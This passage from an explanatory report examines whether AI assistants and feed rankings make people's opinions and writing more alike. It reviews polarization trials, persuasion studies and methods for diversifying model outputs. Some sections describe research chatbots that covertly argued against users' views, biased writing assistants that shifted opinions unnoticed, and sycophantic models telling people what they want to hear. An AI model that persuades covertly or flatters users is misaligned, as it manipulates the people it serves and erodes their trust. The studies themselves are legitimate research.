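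This finding relies on a single question, which the researchers asked only at the end, and on 28 people in the diverse group. The effect also varied greatly with people's politics. By the study's estimates, the diverse feed raised tolerance by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale for the most conservative users, made almost no difference to those in the middle, and lowered it by about 1.1 points for the most liberal. With so few people these figures are very rough, but they don't support a general claim that diverse news makes people more tolerant. In any case, someone can relate to an opposing view without moving towards it.

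### Opposing content and bridging content

Some researchers think that platforms have been adding the wrong kind of variety. They favour bridging content, meaning posts that people in opposing political camps both value. Suppose a platform can show one of three posts, and knows what share of each camp would approve of it:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Lower of the two |
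| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the right | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Attack on the left | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Report on a local water shortage | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that ranks by predicted approval shows left-leaning readers the post attacking the right. If the platform has to add opposing content, it might add the post attacking the left, which these readers will probably find insulting. A bridging system could instead rank each post by its approval rate among left-leaning or right-leaning readers, whichever is lower, and would show them the report on the water shortage.

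Opposing content may make people curious about the other side, but it can also remind them why they dislike it. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes an experiment in which 1,611 users saw a feed that either matched or opposed their politics. Interest in talking to the feed's owner was 16.4 points higher among those who saw the opposing feed, but the feed alone did not make them more empathetic.

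Bridging also affects how alike people's feeds are. In the example, bridging gives both camps the same report, whereas ranking by approval gives each camp a different post. A platform that reduces hostility this way might therefore lower between-person diversity in what people read.

#### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several of these ideas on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US election. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for up to six months. The researchers randomly gave each person either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

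- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which people or groups took positions unusual for their side.
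- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop would undo about two and a half years of growth. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

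The effect is small, and with ten main outcomes tested, one result at the 5% level could easily be luck. Luck is less likely given that the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction and earlier experiments found something similar. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down people's X feeds for ten days. Those people saw about 91% fewer of these posts than a control group did. According to Stray and colleagues, this reduced affective polarization by 2.1 points on the same scale.

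The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the Facebook trial probably found no effect because it added content from the other side without favoring bridging content. This is plausible, but the challenge's results only partly support it. Neither Diverse Approval nor Uprank Bridging had a significant effect by itself. The two rankings with significant effects were Add News, which didn't select for bridging, and the one that also moved toxic posts down. The differences between the five rankings could be chance, so it's too early to say that bridging works better than other kinds of variety. Showing people less hostility may matter at least as much as bridging.

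The difference from the Facebook trial is also small. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations among their participants, so they would probably have detected an effect of 0.027, but only barely.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured feelings about parties, violence and the platforms, not how much people's opinions on policy varied. It also couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect that would have a larger effect, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

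### Assistants that argue for one side

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported an experiment in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. Both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes later work on biased writing assistants, in which most people didn't notice the influence and warnings didn't reduce it. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also changed opinions more than the same suggestions in a fixed text.

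Newer models are persuasive when instructed to be. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

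In all these experiments, the researchers chose a political issue as the subject of the conversation or text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

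Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue about the policy only after its user mentioned it, which many users may rarely have done. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people to have those conversations.

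The chatbot argued against each person's view, so supporters of the policy heard objections and opponents heard arguments for it. If it persuaded them, the two sides would move closer together, perhaps without changing the average. In the five-person example, 0.36 standard deviations is 7.6 points. If the two people below 50 rose by that much and the two above fell by that much, the average would still be 50, but the standard deviation would drop from 21.2 to 14.9. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations would lower it only to 20.6. A company's assistant would be more likely to lean the same way with everyone, which would also shift the average.

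*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they could make people more confident. If less confident people give answers nearer the middle of a scale, the measured spread of opinion would fall even though nobody had been persuaded to adopt a common position.

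### Conversations without a side

Most people don't use an assistant instructed to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what ordinary political conversations with an assistant do to the variation in people's opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and climate, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

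People's opinions became slightly more varied. The standard deviation of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.11 for questions about US politics and 0.10 for AI policy. Increases this large would be unlikely by chance if nothing had changed, but the difference from the travel group was less clear (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't change significantly.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these results with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which random samples of citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups. Conversations with the models tended to move average opinions in the same direction as the polls had. But the polls had also reduced the standard deviation by 0.13 and narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points. Judged by averages alone, talking to a model would have looked much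 like talking to other citizens.

One possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. A fellow citizen who disagrees is more likely to say so than a model is. Hewitt and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. People with no firm view may also have started near the middle and picked a side after thinking about the issue.

The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, with no significant overall differences. Users of different assistants could therefore shift in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied values instead of policy opinions. In their experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on three personal dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to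 recommend anything, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

All three assistants shifted people's priorities towards their own interests 0.31–0.43 points more than the fixed text did. The effect had almost disappeared by the third dilemma. Each assistant gave different people very similar replies (average cosine similarity of about 0.89), but neither people's values nor the advice they wrote clearly became more alike during the second task.

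By the third dilemma, people's value profiles had become 8–22% less spread out in the three assistant groups and 12% more spread out in the comparison group. The difference came from how strongly people ranked some values above others, not from which values they ranked highest. For example, two people who prefer tradition to achievement, one strongly and one slightly, can become more alike without either changing their order of priorities. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the spread oddly narrowed only after the average shift had faded, and about half of the difference came from the comparison group becoming more varied.

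Average opinions can fail to reveal a change in spread, as happened in one study of group discussions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people prepared for a discussion with an AI that guided them in reflecting on their views. Over the whole study, people became more opposed to facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, however they had prepared. But the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group narrowed most among those who had used the AI. This measure depends on only two people per group, so it is sensitive to a single unusual answer.

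Convergence can also look like polarization. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people's beliefs clustered more at the ends of the scale after they saw an AI's answer in a fact-checking task. People may have split into two camps, or nearly everyone may have become sure that the same claims were true and the others false. Calculating the spread of beliefs separately for each claim would show which happened.

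### Different assistants for different people

People might also choose assistants that agree with them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people interact with assistants that expressed particular opinions. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their views, and found them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. If companies personalize assistants to match users' views, or if each political camp adopts its own assistant, opinions could converge among the users of each assistant while the camps move further apart.

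The variance of a whole population has a part for each of these effects:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose two equally large groups both start with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so the total variance is 400. Each group then adopts a different assistant. Opinions within each group converge until the standard deviation is 16, but one group's average falls to 38 and the other's rises to 62. The total variance is 16² + 12², still 400. A national survey would show no change in the spread, even though each assistant had made its own users more alike.

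People also affect each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes discussions in which a model suggested messages and people could change groups between rounds. According to the paper, the suggestions can make people sort themselves less by opinion, but people who used more of them didn't end up among more varied opinions than people who used few. This is consistent with an effect on the whole network, since a friendlier message may influence whether someone else stays in the group. Comparing heavy and light users in the same community would miss such an effect.

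Simulations can explore these group effects with few resources. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew simulated groups away from extreme views. But the group members weren't people, so the result is a hypothesis to test rather than evidence about society.

### A study that could detect convergence

To find out whether assistants make a society's opinions more alike, researchers would need to name the spread of opinions as a main outcome before they start. For each question, they could report the overall standard deviation, the spread among users of the same assistant, and the distance between those groups' averages. They should also include questions that people rarely discuss with assistants, because if opinions on those converge just as much, something other than assistants is probably responsible.

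A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, is better suited to measuring convergence than a new sample each year. With new samples, the spread of opinions can change because different people answered. A panel also shows whether people with opposing views moved towards each other. It should run for years, since eight weeks or even six months may be too short for small influences to build up. Researchers could ask participants to share their assistant logs, because people may not remember how often they discussed a subject with the assistant.

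The panel still needs a comparison group. As with writing tools, a staggered launch could provide one. The company should choose whole towns or workplaces at random to get the assistant first, because people who don't use it still talk to people who do and read what they write. Some communities could also get a single assistant and others a mixture. If assistants cause convergence, it should be stronger where everyone has the same one.

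Such a study would have to be large. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the standard deviation is about

n = 7.84 / f²

where f is the size of the fall as a proportion. A 5% fall requires about 3,100 people per group, and a 2% fall requires about 19,600. Surveying people beforehand reduces these numbers, while assigning whole towns increases them. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people per assistant, and could reliably detect only a change of about a quarter of the original spread.

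Researchers could start with data from the 2020 Facebook trial, which people outside the original team can get access to. Each group had more than 11,000 people. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a fall of about 2.6% in the spread of opinions on any question that everyone answered.

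## Ways to make assistants' answers more varied, and what they cost

Developers can make an assistant's answers more varied by changing how they sample its text, prompt it or train it. In tests, several of these methods produce much more varied output with little apparent loss of quality. But most tests measure variety among one model's outputs and use another model to judge quality, so they don't show whether users are satisfied or whether different people end up reading different things.

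### What carries over from recommenders

A recommendation list can show five views side by side, while an assistant usually gives one answer. Taking turns between topics still works if the answer gives each view a paragraph. The alternative is to give one view per answer and vary it from person to person, so that one person gets the case for a policy and the next gets the case against it. This would be harmless for film suggestions, but many people who asked a political question would reasonably feel misled.

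An assistant also has no catalogue to re-rank. A developer can create a small one by having the model write several drafts, then apply a recommender's rules to them, such as dropping the draft most similar to the others. Five drafts cost about five times as much to generate as one, and the method only helps if they differ. Spreading answers evenly across users is also harder, because two answers rarely match word for word. The developer would first have to group answers that mean the same thing.

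Users seldom see what an assistant tells other people, so their clicks and ratings can't be used to train the system to vary its answers between people. The provider has the logs and could coordinate the assistant's answers across users, like the matching algorithm that gave three readers three different articles, but none of the methods below does this.

A recommender can swap one good film for another without misinforming anyone, but some questions people ask an assistant have only one right answer. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) therefore treats diversity as meaningful only if it widens the range of valid, useful outputs. Random exploration and matching a chosen mix remain reasonable for questions with several good answers. For questions with only one, an assistant can still vary its examples and explanations.

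### One balanced summary for everyone

Researchers use the term Overton pluralism for answers that cover several defensible views. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures for it. If H is the set of views that people hold and M is the set of views in the answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

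Suppose a town plans to charge drivers who enter the centre, and residents hold three views: charge everyone, charge nobody, or exempt local workers. An answer with all three views and an invented fourth has coverage of 3/3 and validity of 3/4.

Now suppose three residents ask an assistant about the plan, and each gets three paragraphs. The assistant could answer in four ways:

| | Same single view for all | Same balanced summary for all | A different view each | A different balanced summary each |
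| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views that each person reads | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Different paragraphs in all | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Paragraphs that any two people share | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of each answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the assistant replaces the single view with the balanced summary, each resident reads three views instead of one. But all three residents still read the same text, so between-person diversity stays at zero. Coverage and validity can't measure this because they are calculated for one answer at a time.

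Residents who read the same summary also share any flaws in it, such as a missing fourth view or a badly made case for one side. But a shared summary fits the deliberative theory of democracy, so it might be quite a good way to inform residents before a vote.

There are two main ways to include several perspectives in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which collects text from models that represent different communities and uses another model to merge it. Running several models is slower and more complicated, so the paper's method trains one model to give several perspectives. Both methods make each answer more varied, but neither gives different people different answers.

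### Raising the temperature

The easiest method is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. In the example with five bakery names, a temperature of 2 would lower the leading name's probability from 0.6 to 0.38, and the chance that two strangers get the same name from 40% to 24%.

A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose 1,000 unsuitable tokens share 1% of the probability and the five names share the rest. The unsuitable tokens' share would rise to 23% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 61% at 2.

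Raising the temperature may add little variety to a heavily tuned model's answers. If one answer has a probability of 98% and the only alternative has 2%, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves the first at 93%. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a test of temperatures from 0.2 to 1 on several versions of the OLMo model. Only the version trained just on example answers changed much, with its self-similarity score falling from 99.2 to 76.9. Telling models to avoid their earlier stories didn't make the stories varied either.

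Raising the temperature above 1 doesn't reliably make answers more varied. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a temperature of 2 produced fragmented text, and some model families showed unexpectedly little variety between runs. Wu and colleagues found that changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to prevent the narrowing they saw in book reviews.

Raising the temperature may make a model's answers to the same question vary more, so people who ask that question may get different answers. It doesn't reliably add more views to a single answer.

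### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt, asking the model for five answers and a probability for each. An app can then show all five or pick one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The prompt can also require every probability to be below 0.10, which leads to more unusual answers.

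Their explanation is that tuning pushes a model towards the most typical response to whatever it receives. A model asked for a joke therefore tells a familiar one, but it gives a range of jokes when asked for five with probabilities, because a range is the typical response to that request.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary prompt did, with variety measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. In a separate test on poems, a base model scored 45.4% for variety. After preference tuning, the model scored 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so verbalized sampling recovered more than half of the lost variety.

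People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | Five answers in a list | Five answers with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced most of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) suggests that asking for probabilities as well may often be unnecessary. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 89.8% coverage in up to 50 answers when asked for a plain list, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model reached 88.6% with a plain list and 89.8% with probabilities.

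Asking for several answers produced poems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge, scored about the same as poems from other prompts, but this method lowered quality more in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues also report that human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%, but people were rating the variety of the poems, not their quality.

A user who sees all five answers gets more variety within one response. If software picks one, the variety appears across repeated answers. The gain in variety between people could be much smaller. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* criticizes some diversity methods for offering the same type of creativity to everyone who asks similar questions. Suppose everyone gets the same five bakery names. If people are equally likely to choose each name, two people have a 20% chance of choosing the same one, but if everyone takes the first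 name, they will always match.

It's better to have ordinary software make the random choice than to leave it to the user or the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training models to sample the distributions they state. It also notes that more varied output doesn't necessarily match a particular distribution, so a developer who wants a specific mix has to check for it.

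### Rewarding good answers that are rare

Ordinary preference tuning often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose the pair differently. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Have the model write a pool of answers, and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
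3. Take the most unusual answer from the top group and the most common one from the bottom group.
4. Train the model to prefer the first to the second.

For example, a model might write these four bakery names:

| Name | Quality score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Crust | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Second Rise | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| The Bread Shop | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Bun Bun Bun | 0.30 | 0.1 |

Ordinary tuning would train the model to prefer Golden Crust to Bun Bun Bun, making an already common name more common. Suppose instead that the top group includes every answer scoring within 0.12 of the best, and the bottom group every answer within 0.12 of the worst, where 0.12 is 20% of the score range. The new method would then train the model to prefer Second Rise to The Bread Shop. A wider margin allows more unusual answers but also weaker ones.

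In one test, a small Llama model invented characters with a first name, a birthplace and a job. After ordinary preference tuning, with new training pairs generated as the model learned, an average of 8.5% of these details were unique. With Lanchantin and colleagues' new method, 54.1% were unique. That is more than six times as many, though the paper reports the difference of 45.6 percentage points as a 45.6% improvement. Quality scores were almost the same for both methods.

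Their other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, refers to lists of five keywords for a story. The quality score for these lists fell by 6.4%. When the researchers turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories, the same setting produced 15% more distinct words than ordinary preference tuning, with a 2.3% lower quality score. The widest margin they tested produced 30% more distinct words and a 6.7% lower score.

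It's hard to know what a 2.3% drop would mean to a reader, because the score came from a reward model that the researchers had also used to choose the training pairs for the keywords. Like a higher temperature, the method makes repeated answers more varied, so people who ask for the same thing should get answers that differ more.

### Matching the spread of human answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on descriptions of tasks, each followed by many possible answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it, rather than to prefer one answer. The data come from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, poems and random numbers.

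This encourages the model to reproduce the spread of answers. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and the model gives yes a probability of p, its average training loss is

loss = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6. In the earlier example with the same 60–40 split, preference tuning ended up at a p of 0.98, where the loss would be 1.58. The method resembles calibration in recommenders, except that it matches a population's mix of answers rather than one person's history.

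Sorensen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a task description, the new models gave an average of 36.7 different valid answers in 100 attempts. The ordinary tuned versions gave 11.7, because they repeated answers, and the base models gave 5.8, because most of their answers were invalid. The new models also matched the distributions of human answers much better than the ordinary tuned versions.

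People judged whether answers to open-ended requests were valid, but did not rate how much they liked the answers. On one set of 100 requests, the new method produced more distinct valid answers than both alternatives. On another set, it did no better than the base model, often because its answers broke requirements such as a five-word limit.

The main drawback is that these models aren't designed for chat and generally do worse than ordinary tuned models on standard tests. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually need separate models for chat and for varied answers. The extra variety again appears across repeated answers to the same question, which suits a request for story ideas, but a person who asks a political question once might get only one view. And if a fifth of people believe something false, a model that matches the spread of people's answers will repeat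 the mistake about a fifth of the time.

### Giving raters more varied answers

Preference tuning can only learn from the answers raters see. Someone coping with a loss might want a reply that draws on their faith, but raters can't express that preference if all the sample replies are secular.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. This figure may exaggerate people's dissatisfaction, because the main analysis left out cases where people preferred an ordinary answer from Llama.

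When a model wrote four answers separately, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking it to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. One model given this prompt also produced more useful training data than 21 models answering separately. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers were much better at following a chosen set of values, according to a judge based on GPT-4o.

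The researchers then used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. Such data are expensive because raters earn $28 to $90 an hour.

Whether the dataset makes an assistant's answers more varied depends on how developers use it. If they average all the ratings into one reward model, a modest majority preference can still lead the assistant to give everyone nearly the same answer. Training a model to match the spread of preferences could add variety across repeated answers, and using the data for personalization could add variety between people.

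### Personalization

Netflix's engineers made recommendations less concentrated by matching them better to each user. The closest equivalent for assistants is personalization. The more an assistant knows about two people, the better it can base differences in its answers on differences between them.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled the effect on writing style. Each writer has a preferred style r, the assistant has a style q, and λ is how strongly the writer conforms to it. The writer's style settles at

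p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose one writer prefers formal phrasing 80% of the time, another prefers it 20% of the time, and a shared assistant uses it 50% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the writers settle at 65% and 35%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

Now give each writer an assistant that learns from that writer's own text with weight ρ and from everyone's average with weight 1 − ρ. Under the paper's update rules, the gap becomes

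final gap = original gap × (1 − λ)/(1 − λρ)

With ρ at 0.8, the gap is 50 points, and with ρ at 1 it returns to 60. Personalization can therefore preserve most of the differences between people even if they all conform to their assistants. But this model simplifies style, and real users might conform more to an assistant that already sounds like them.

The Spotify podcast trial suggested that personalization can reduce the variety of what each person consumes. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) warns against limiting a personalized model to one narrow pattern when its user has several plausible preferences or styles.

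Evidence from users is limited. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. The model used an intake survey, its memory of earlier conversations or no personal information. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed. Personalization did change some people's willingness to share information or seek advice, so it has benefits and drawbacks beyond variety. The study did not focus on whether different people got different advice.

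### Two assistants with different roles

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a different setup can keep people's writing from becoming more alike. People wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, with about five minutes for each. Some worked alone, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and some had both, each with its own role. For an argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

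The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 among people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The two-assistant setup changed both the number of models and their roles, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

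In the single-assistant group, some people used Claude and others used ChatGPT. Their essays might have been more alike if everyone had used the same model. The study also dropped 172 of its 419 participants, mostly because of failed checks or very short essays, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

GPT-5.2 rated the essays' quality on a five-point scale. Essays written with one assistant scored 0.33 points higher than those written alone, and essays written with two scored 0.23 points higher. The difference between using one assistant and using two was not significant. GPT-5.2's scores broadly agreed with those of human raters on 83 essays, but it was also one of the models that had helped people write.

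Users found the pair of assistants less helpful than the single one, and more often felt overwhelmed or confused by it. One participant was distracted when both made suggestions in quick succession. The method may preserve diversity between people, but in this form it makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A developer could try showing the second assistant's comments only when the writer asks for them.

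### Model judges and real users

A model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores may not reflect what users want. Jiang and colleagues found that model scores match people's ratings less closely when answers are similar in quality or when people disagree about them. Variety matters most in these cases. If the model's scores are also biased towards familiar text, diversification will seem to reduce quality more than it does.

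| Method | Where it can add variety | Evidence on quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced summary | Within one answer | No user ratings found |
| Higher temperature | Across repeated answers | Incoherent text at high settings |
| Verbalized sampling | Within one response, or across repeated answers if software picks one | Model scores; people rated only variety |
| Diverse preference optimization | Across repeated answers | Reward-model scores |
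| Spectrum tuning | Across repeated answers | People judged validity; lower scores on standard tests |
| Varied preference data | Among the answers that raters see | People chose between answers; a model judged the trained models |
| Personalization | Between people | Users rated usefulness and closeness |
| Two assistants with roles | Between people, and in the advice each person gets | Model scores with human checks; users found one assistant more helpful |

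Methods that add variety across repeated answers probably also increase variety between people, but this isn't certain. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) explains that the variety of a model's output can't show whether using the model makes people's ideas more alike. That requires a comparison with people who don't use it, as in the experiment with two assistants. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) notes that many proposed fixes don't generalize, because they require access to the model or data that may not be available.

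### Live trials

The closest thing to a live diversity trial tested the questions an assistant suggests before a conversation starts. Wu, Liang and colleagues (*Bridging Passive and Active*, 2026) found that 1% of the suggestions on their ByteDance platform received 70% of the exposure. They built a recommender that also learned from questions users typed themselves. It grouped these questions by meaning and corrected for each group's popularity.

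In a randomized trial, the new system showed 30.65% more distinct suggestions, and users clicked on 56.50% more distinct ones. People used the app on 0.04% more days. This suggests that more variety needn't drive people away, but the paper doesn't report margins of error or satisfaction ratings. The system chose its suggestions from a catalogue of prepared questions, so this is another recommender trial and doesn't show what would happen if the assistant's answers became more varied.

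An older trial, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did change the replies. It tested a system on Chai, an entertainment chatbot platform, that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over 30 days, users spent more time with the blend than with any of the three models alone or with the much larger GPT-3.5, and the paper also reports better retention than with GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues think the blend gave more varied replies, but they didn't measure this. Users may instead have spent more time with it because the models had complementary strengths. People who want entertainment may also value surprise more than people who want tax advice.

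Companies could test more varied answers in a controlled trial. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week trial of a newly trained assistant with about 6,700 users per group. The share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, although sessions became 19% shorter and total active time didn't change.

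The trial's margin of error was about 1.6 percentage points either way. Although it didn't test diversity, a diversity trial of the same size could detect a moderate loss of users within a week, but not a small one. Comparing random pairs of users, as platforms could do for recommenders, would show whether the answers they got to similar questions had become less alike.

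## Whether providers should set diversity targets

A diversity target is a stated level of variety that a system's output must reach on a chosen measure. For example, a company could promise that its assistant won't suggest the same bakery name to more than a third of the people who ask for one. Few users would ask for such a promise, because each sees only one answer. The case for a target therefore depends on effects that users don't notice.

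### A cost that ratings miss

Suppose an assistant can recommend a familiar novel, which the average reader would rate 8 out of 10, or a lesser-known one that would get 7.7. An assistant trained on ratings will recommend the familiar novel to everyone. But people also benefit from each other's reading. If someone reads the lesser-known novel and tells five friends about it, and each gains 0.1 from hearing about something new, the total gain is 0.5. That is more than the 0.3 the reader lost, but the provider's data show only the loss, because the friends never rate the recommendation.

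Economists call this kind of side effect an externality. Collecting better ratings wouldn't correct it, since each user's rating of their own answer is already accurate. Similarly, in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, ideas from GPT-4 improved individual stories but made them more alike.

The argument works only if the side effect is larger than the loss to the user, and nobody has measured whether it is. If each friend gained 0.05, the total would be 0.25 and the familiar novel would be the better recommendation. Sameness also has a benefit, because friends who have all read the same novel can discuss it. So satisfaction data can't settle whether assistants should be more varied, but the argument doesn't show that they should be.

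### The monoculture model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that shared advice can leave the people who follow it worse off, even if it is more accurate than the advice each would otherwise have used. Their example is two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The model makes these assumptions:

- Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see.
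- A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.
- The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list, and candidates always accept.

All the rankings contain errors. In one version, called the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) ∝ φ^(−d)

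where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and φ is the accuracy. An accuracy of 1 is pure guesswork, and higher values make the correct order more likely.

Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two would add almost nothing. If the firms' own evaluators have an accuracy of 2 and the algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2, the evaluators rank the outstanding candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time.

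If both firms use the algorithm and the first firm misses the outstanding candidate, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is the outstanding candidate 69% of the time. If both use their own evaluators and the first firm misses, the second firm has a fresh ranking and hires the outstanding candidate 73% of the time. This more than makes up for the evaluators' lower accuracy, so one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate 88.4% of the time with separate evaluators, compared with 87.6% with the algorithm.

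The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 43.1% | 44.2% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it, and each ends up with a 43.8% chance, although each would have had a 44.2% chance if both had kept their own evaluators.

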